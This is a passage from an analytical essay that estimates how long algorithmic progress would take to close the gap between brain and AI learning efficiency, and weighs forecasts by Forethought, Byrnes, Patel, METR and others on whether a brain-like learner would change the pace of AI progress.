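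| Combining the traits of the ablest people | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 |
| Faster, fuller communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000 and the high ones to about 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden thought the high product was extreme and suspected some double counting, so they cut it to 10¹⁰.

The largest item in the list is also one of the weakest. Under the Chinchilla formula, a network should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, but Davidson and Houlden count 10¹⁴ synapses in the brain and only 10⁹ pieces of data, one for each second of 30 years. Taken literally, the formula implies that a smaller network trained on more data could match a brain-sized one with about 30,000 times less computation. But this applies the formula far outside the ratios of data to parameters that anyone has tested. The saving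 would also widen the data gap, because it comes from using more data.

Better teaching also has a limit. If an AI needs some equivalent of a person's first three years, when a child learns to see, move and talk, and nobody can shorten that stage, then better lessons afterwards could cut the 30 years in the estimate by a factor of ten at most. Davidson and Houlden meant their range as a limit on how capable a system could become with a fixed amount of computation. They think the limit on reducing the computation needed for a fixed ability could be much closer. The formula for years needs this second limit, which they did not estimate.

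Forethought adds the 5 orders of magnitude it estimates are needed to reach the brain's efficiency to these 4 to 10 beyond it, and takes the midpoint, 12, as the room left for better software. At a threefold gain each year, 12 orders of magnitude would take 25 years. Davidson and Houlden equate their total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with "6-16 years" of progress because they assume a tenfold gain each year, which includes growth in chips. Algorithmic progress at threefold a year would take 13 to 34 years to achieve the same gains. They acknowledge that gains this large would far exceed any on record. The biggest example they found was a 100-fold fall, over three years, in the computation needed to match GPT-2.

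Forethought estimates two further limits, which concern hardware:

- **Chip efficiency.** Current technology leaves room for a 200-fold gain. Landauer's principle would allow about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule if each operation erases ten bits, compared with about 10¹³ today, which is a gain of more than a million. Cannell would put the limit much lower.
- **Number of chips.** AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, for a total of 300,000-fold. Capturing all the sun's output would add a factor of a billion.

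Adding software brings the total to about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 32 using all of the sun's energy. These are rough estimates of physical limits, and Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could stop progress much earlier. Better chips, and more of them, also wouldn't change the compute gap, because they make operations cheaper without reducing how many a learner needs.

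### Larger budgets do not close the gap

Growing budgets affect the last column of the first table in the same way. At a combined growth rate of 15 times a year, a developer's training runs would grow 40-fold and its methods would improve 12-fold in 2.3 years, for a total factor of 500. The developer could then train a model as good as one trained with Grok 4's methods and 500 times its computation, but the developer's methods would still need 40 times as much computation as a brain to reach a given ability.

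Making up for the brain's advantage with larger training runs also becomes expensive quickly. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run 40 times as large as Grok 4's would cost about $20 billion, which the largest companies could afford. The 100,000-fold gap starts from a run of 10²⁹ FLOP, and 4.3 years of growth would multiply that by more than 900. At the same price per FLOP, the resulting run would cost about $90 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output. Cheaper chips would reduce the bill, but not to an amount any company could pay, so 4.3 years is not a realistic forecast.

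### A rate for computation does not apply to data

Converting the data gap into years with a rate measured in computation mixes two resources. A 50,000- to 500,000-fold gap in words would equal 10 to 12 years of progress at a threefold improvement per year, but nobody has shown that the need for words falls at that rate.

One argument for using the rate anyway is a claim, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that a model learns as much from one token as older models did from several. If so, progress that saves computation would also save data. But part of the gain may come from better text rather than better learning, and the switch to Chinchilla's balance saved computation by training smaller models on more data.

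The only established rate of improvement in sample efficiency comes from Atari games and simulated control tasks, where the data needed for the same performance has halved every 5 to 18 months. At that rate, the gap in words between people and language models would take 6.5 to 28 years to close, but there is no evidence that language follows the same trend.

### Rates may fall

Past progress has depended on rapidly growing research teams. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that staff at frontier laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Davidson and Houlden cite evidence from computer vision that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times whenever the total research effort doubled. If the same holds for language models:

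1. A gap of 500 is about nine doublings of efficiency.
2. Nine doublings need 9 / 1.4, or 6.4, doublings of total research, which is about 85 times all the research done so far.
3. With staff growing 2.4-fold a year, that takes about five years, close to the 5.7 in the table.
4. If staff growth slowed to 20% a year, it would take about 16 years.

A gap of 100,000 would need about 3,700 times all the research done so far.

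Algorithmic progress may also depend on growing computation. Gundlach and colleagues could account for gains of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023, a total of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 352-fold of this. The other changes together gave about 10-fold in 11 years, or 1.2 times a year. At that rate, closing a 500-fold gap would take 30 years. The transformer's advantage also grows with the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to slow if shortages of energy or chips limit computation. Ho and colleagues checked their estimated sixfold rate against individual models, but had too little data from those models to tell whether the rate depends on scale.

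### Rates may rise

AI systems could replace the extra researchers. Davidson and Houlden consider an AI that can do the work of every researcher at a company, with 30 copies for each person, all thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would then run 2 to 32 times faster than in recent years, with a median of 8. A speed-up divides the number of years by the same factor:

| Speed-up | Gap of 500 | Gap of 100,000 |
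|---|---|---|
| None (3 times a year) | 5.7 years | 10.5 years |
| 2 times faster | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 8 times faster | 8 months | 16 months |
| 32 times faster | 2 months | 4 months |

These times start when such an AI exists, and they assume that the speed-up lasts. The estimate of the speed-up is based on judgement, simple models and small surveys, including one survey of five researchers. Copies of an AI can think quickly, but they still need computation to test their ideas, and Davidson and Houlden assume that the amount of computation stays fixed.

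For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research must yield more than one doubling of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. It found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of its simulations but warns against reading that share as a probability.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would accelerate by itself if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been around 9% per point since companies began using coding agents, and it appears to be rising. The calculation is rough and relies on self-reported gains, but it's a reason not to assume either that the old rate of progress will hold or that progress has already begun to accelerate by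 itself.

### A new algorithm could arrive as a jump

The formula assumes steady progress, but the transformer brought a large gain at once. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that it was 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 budgets, which equals about four years of progress at 3 times a year. Another change of that size would cut a gap of 500 to 6.5, which ordinary progress could close in under two years. The formula can't predict when such a change will come.

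A discovery would still take time to have an effect. Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* describes how engineers would have to rewrite a newly invented brain-like algorithm, spread it over many chips, scale it up and run the training. Researchers might also fail to recognise it at first. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale may show only a modest advantage in small experiments, or even do worse than existing methods.

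### How much depends on the brain estimate

The brain's advantage is worth between about one and ten years of progress, depending only on which estimate of the brain's speed is used. The table uses Grok 4's training computation and a lifetime of 32 years.

| Brain FLOP/s | Compute gap | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50,000 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| 10¹⁴ | 5,000 | 7.8 | 4.8 |
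| 10¹⁵ | 500 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 10¹⁶ | 50 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

For the estimate based on complex neurons, 10²¹ FLOP/s, the formula gives a negative number of years because there is no gap to close.

The formula also needs more than the brain estimates provide. Carlsmith explains in his summary for Open Philanthropy that his figures do not establish what training process might produce a system that matches the brain. An artificial learner without the head start that evolution gives a baby might need more than a human lifetime's computation.

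### Conclusions that hold across the range

If algorithmic progress continues at a factor of 3 to 6 a year, any compute gap between a factor of 5 and 100,000 closes within about 11 years, and even a gap of a million closes in less than 13. The size of the gap is therefore a poor argument that human-level AI is many decades away. Someone who expects it to take that long needs a reason to think that progress will slow to a factor of about 1.2 a year, or that computation isn't the main obstacle.

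Both are reasonable positions. Most of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from one invention, and there is no reliable rate of progress to divide the data gap by. The formula also can't predict when a model will first gain an ability that no model has yet.

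## Would brain-level efficiency change the pace of AI?

Suppose that next year researchers found a learning method as efficient as the brain's. Some people who follow AI expect this would bring progress forward a little without changing its pace. Steven Byrnes expects it would take AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within two years. They disagree about what limits progress now and whether a more efficient learner would remove that limit.

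### Spreading the cost of training

Dwarkesh Patel thinks the data gap is real and isn't closing, but he explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast site why AI companies can tolerate it. Nobody would pay to train a person who had to read every public code repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, because that person would be close to retirement before starting work and could then handle only one project at a time. A model can do the same reading in months, on many chips at once, and the company can then run as many copies as customers will pay for.

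The cost of one session with a model is the training cost divided by the number of sessions, plus the cost of running the model for that session. Over ten billion sessions, Grok 4's $490 million training run comes to about 5 cents per session. A model that needed a thousandth of the computation to train would save nearly all of the 5 cents, but it wouldn't necessarily be cheaper to run. A customer who uses the model in place of an hour of a programmer's time would hardly notice the saving.

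By the same calculation, the argument fails for skills that are rarely used. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. If each banker worked 200 hours, the examples cost about $3 million, or 30 cents per use over ten million uses. A new employee would learn a single factory's procedures in a few weeks. If a company spent $3 million to teach a model those procedures and used the skill a thousand times, each use would cost $3,000.

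Patel's argument therefore covers tasks that many customers share, and AI companies' revenue suggests those tasks are worth a lot. He doesn't extend it to all office work. Some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

### How fast AI is improving without it

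A more efficient learner would also have to improve on a trend that is already steep. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
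2. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time people needed.
3. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

A two-hour horizon means the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person, new to the project, two hours. The model usually works several times faster.

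METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data, lists horizons of 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later. The 12-hour figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours because few of METR's tasks were that long, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, its horizon falls to about 70 minutes.

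METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results under a title that also describes the capabilities as getting harder to measure. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, also shows steady growth. Its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rate close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

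Anthropic may be moving faster than that. METR examined the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and estimated that since October 2025 it had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (range 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and none to faster growth in computing. METR saw no major obstacle in data, algorithms or computing over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Before the report was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calculates in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving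 AI less than a year away. If that were right, a brain-like algorithm would have little time to change the pace of AI before then.

These measurements mostly cover work that software can check. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the benchmarks with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI on real research, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than the trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completed 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

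The trends are therefore good evidence that AI can improve quickly without learning efficiently, at least on tasks with plenty of practice material and a clear test of success. They are much weaker evidence about work that lacks both, where a more efficient learner should help most.

### A jump or a faster rate

How much a discovery matters in the long run depends on whether it brings future progress forward once or makes progress faster from then on.

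Suppose the computation in the largest training runs grows 5-fold a year and better methods make each operation 6 times as useful each year, which is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. Together these give a 30-fold gain a year. A new algorithm that made learning 500 times as compute-efficient would then equal log(500)/log(30), or 1.8, years of progress. Every later model would arrive 1.8 years sooner, but the yearly gain would still be 30-fold.

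A new algorithm could instead get more capability out of each increase in computation. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of computation, so 5-fold yearly growth in computation adds 0.27 a year. Better methods add another 0.30. If a new algorithm doubled the gain from computation and left the gain from better methods unchanged, the total yearly gain would rise from 0.57 to 0.84, or by almost half.

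The table expresses both cases as years of progress at today's pace.

| Years after the discovery | No discovery | 500-fold jump | Double the gain from added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 14.8 |

The jump stays ahead for almost four years, and then the faster rate overtakes it for good. A single discovery can bring both a jump and a faster rate, as the transformer did.

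A jump can also raise the rate indirectly. If it lets AI systems do research that only people could do before, the number of effective researchers rises and methods improve faster. Forethought mainly tries to determine whether AI needs to learn efficiently before it can do that research.

### Could AI research speed up without efficient learners?

Forethought expects data shortages to slow a rapid acceleration of AI research but not prevent it. It starts from the point at which a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone, and assumes that people and AI together would then supply ten times as much research labour as people alone. If labour and computing each account for half of progress, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3).

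The AI systems at that point would still learn from far more data than people do. Forethought expects this to cause two problems:

- **No library for new ideas.** Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI systems invent a replacement, there will be only a few papers to learn from, and the systems may fall below human level on their own invention.
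- **No better teachers.** Developers can now improve their data by paying experts or by copying what experts have made. Once models surpass those experts, AI systems will have to create better examples themselves, which takes more computation.

Forethought argues that both problems slow each step of progress but don't make later steps slower than earlier ones. Suppose that, with no data shortage, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the shortage makes each step take 50% longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second step is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

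This argument is convincing as long as the slowdown is about equal at each step. Forethought gives reasons to expect that, but no measurements. It also acknowledges that some methods may work well only with more computation and data. If progress in methods were half as fast with computing held constant, each doubling of research would yield half as many doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, below the 1 needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Forethought classifies this as a shortage of computing rather than data, but it would stop the acceleration either way.

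Forethought thinks efficient learning matters. It expects AI researchers to invent learning methods about as sample-efficient as people, and then to use them to learn the rest of the world's jobs. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per job. That is enough for a learner as efficient as a person, but probably not for one that needs a thousand times as much. Forethought also accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI takes over AI research, so a more efficient learner could make that happen sooner.

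A commenter on the essay doubted that the acceleration could start before the efficiency gap closed, because judging which experiments are worth running in a field that changes every few months may itself require learning from few examples. METR's finding that models could not design a useful evaluation fits this objection, though it comes from a few tasks.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden change

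Byrnes thinks that the trends above describe the wrong kind of AI. He expects language models to remain useful tools that never become able to found and run a large company unaided, and he expects a different algorithm to get there suddenly. His argument has several premises:

1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated in about 100 million similar units, and it starts from random connections. The design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes that also has to build the rest of the body.
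2. That design, essentially unchanged, let people invent farming, science and rockets, none of which it evolved for. A powerful and fairly simple general learner therefore exists, and nobody has yet discovered how it works.
3. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, so they approach human knowledge quickly and then struggle to go beyond it.
4. The brain's algorithm needs little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and also train it from scratch.
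5. A learner that can reach human understanding without imitation can go beyond it with little extra work. AlphaZero needed a lot of training to match a skilled player and then quickly surpassed everyone.

Byrnes puts the training computation at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 2 × 10²² FLOP, about one-thirtieth of what a brain performs in 18 years at Carlsmith's central estimate. Ten Nvidia H100 chips at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each would do this in 23 days, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects. He estimates that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research and no more than two years.

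Byrnes also expects the new AI to learn jobs as a person would. A developer who wanted today's AI to run a restaurant might collect emails and files from thousands of owners or build a simulated restaurant for practice. The new AI would instead work out how to run the restaurant by reading, asking questions and noticing what goes wrong. One such system could learn any job without a separate project for each, so the amortization argument would no longer give today's models an advantage.

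The first two premises are strong evidence that a more efficient learner is possible. The others are much less secure.

The claim about hardware depends on Byrnes's low estimate of what the brain computes. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the network takes up 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a gaming card with 32 gigabytes. This objection assumes that a synapse is equivalent to a whole parameter, which nobody has established. But his conclusion doesn't need such a low estimate. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, 18 years of a brain's computation at the central estimate would cost about $600,000, still cheap enough to put the algorithm within reach of thousands of groups and make it hard to regulate.

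The same low price makes it puzzling that nobody has found the algorithm. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. Some critics point out that several quite different network designs match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Others reply that these designs may share a limitation because developers train them in the same way.

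A more serious objection is that developers wouldn't use the new algorithm alone. They would probably combine early, weaker versions with language models, or give the algorithm far more text to imitate than any person reads. The combination would become useful sooner than the algorithm alone, and progress would look more like the existing trend than a sudden break. Byrnes replies that a gradual rise would require a problem that takes a long time to fix, and he can't see what it would be. His case for a two-year transition depends on this point, and no existing system tests it.

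The third premise has also weakened since developers began relying on reinforcement learning, because a model can find a solution that no person wrote as long as something can check it. Byrnes thinks the new algorithm is probably 5 to 25 years away, so he doesn't expect it to change the pace of AI much before then.

### Scarce data and slower growth in computing

A more modest case for efficiency starts with the kinds of work where amortization fails, and it doesn't depend on running a superintelligence on a graphics card.

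Robotics is the clearest example. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. Robot data is hard to collect because someone has to move a real machine to produce it. Learning judgement on the job raises a similar problem. A manager may make ten important hiring decisions a year and learn only much later which were mistakes, so a learner that needs thousands of examples won't get them within a career.

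Learning after deployment is where efficiency could change the rate of progress as well as its level. Today's models mostly gain lasting skills when their developer retrains them. If each copy could learn from its own work as a person does, and developers could combine what the copies learned, a widely used model would improve as it worked. Forethought thinks companies may refuse to share the data this requires, because their competitive edge often depends on it. But it expects most companies to accept deals that keep the resulting skills for their own use.

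Efficiency would also matter more if computing grew more slowly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning was about to run out of cheap gains. He compared three ways of spending computation:

- To raise a typical test score from 20% to 80%, a developer can let the model reason for 100 times as long, or do 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.
- A step from one GPT generation to the next took about 100 times as much pretraining, which gives about the same gain as 1,000 times as much reasoning.
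- By the same rule, matching that step with reinforcement learning would take about a million times as much.

Developers could afford large increases in reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the training bill. Once it uses as much computation as pretraining, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training computation by 5.5. More of the gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. Adding customers doesn't spread that cost, so the amortization argument doesn't apply to it.

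Capability scores have kept rising since Ord wrote, so the slowdown he warned about hasn't appeared in the benchmarks. If it does come, a jump in efficiency will equal more years of progress. If computing stopped growing and methods still improved 6-fold a year, a 500-fold gain would equal 3.5 years of progress instead of 1.8, and more if better methods depend on growth in computing.

### Tasks with no practice data

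In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) doubts that efficiency would help even where data is scarce, arguing that for most valuable tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet holds a great deal of writing about negotiating, but very few complete records of negotiations, with every move and its result. Programming is an exception because the code on GitHub is the work itself. Training a model on descriptions of other jobs is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help when there are no examples to learn from.

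Reed also doubts that AI companies can simulate the missing practice. An AI can't tell whether it has improved at a task without a reliable measure of success, and he notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code fixes that automatic graders accept on one popular programming test. For business decisions, the measure is how customers react, which nobody knows in advance. He concludes that AI will have to gain most skills slowly, through use in the real economy.

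Reed's argument is persuasive for a model that stays inside a data centre, but less so for one that has been put to work. A new negotiator also starts with no record of past negotiations to study, and becomes competent after a few dozen real ones. Reed's zero lasts only until the first attempt, and after that sample efficiency determines how many more are needed. Efficiency matters more if real practice is slow and expensive. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learner without varied real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that methods which transfer between very different digital tasks, such as programming, games and accounting software, would probably transfer to physical ones too. The transformer spread from text to images and sound, but it needed large amounts of data for each.

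### How soon a new method could arrive

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if language models fall short, a replacement could come soon. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the field has gone t years without a breakthrough, the chance of one in the next s years is s/(t + s), which is one quarter when s = t/3 and one half when s = t.

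| Size of the breakthrough needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |

Alexander thinks these are upper limits because the number of researchers keeps growing. Byrnes separately reached a broadly similar range of 5 to 25 years. But the rule uses only the date of the last breakthrough, and the next one may not be the one human-level AI needs.

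Alexander also expects a new method to take over where language models stop and continue at the same speed, since laboratories will search seriously for one only when scaling stops working. This is hard to reconcile with his point that companies could immediately give the new method the computing power they already have. A much more efficient method given all of today's chips at once would start well above the old trend, so progress would continue smoothly only if the new method were about as efficient as the old one.

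### Where the two sides differ

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can take over AI research while it still learns slowly. If it can, the faster research will produce efficient learning, and finding it earlier would save a few years at most. If research needs judgement that people develop from a few examples, the efficiency gap limits how much AI can speed up research. Anthropic's apparent speed-up supports the first view, but METR was told that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The useless evaluations support the second view.

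Patel's argument also depends on most of the economic value being in tasks that millions of people share, while the case for efficiency depends on a large part of it being in rare or changing work. Existing trends can continue only if computing keeps growing about fivefold a year, which becomes harder as training runs come to cost tens of billions of dollars.

Byrnes also differs from nearly everyone else in expecting the new learner to need so little computation and development that none of the usual limits on AI would apply to it. A brain-like algorithm that learned quickly but still needed years of engineering would instead produce a jump of the kind in the table above. His forecast requires an algorithm that needs little computation, a fast transition and no useful weaker versions along the way.
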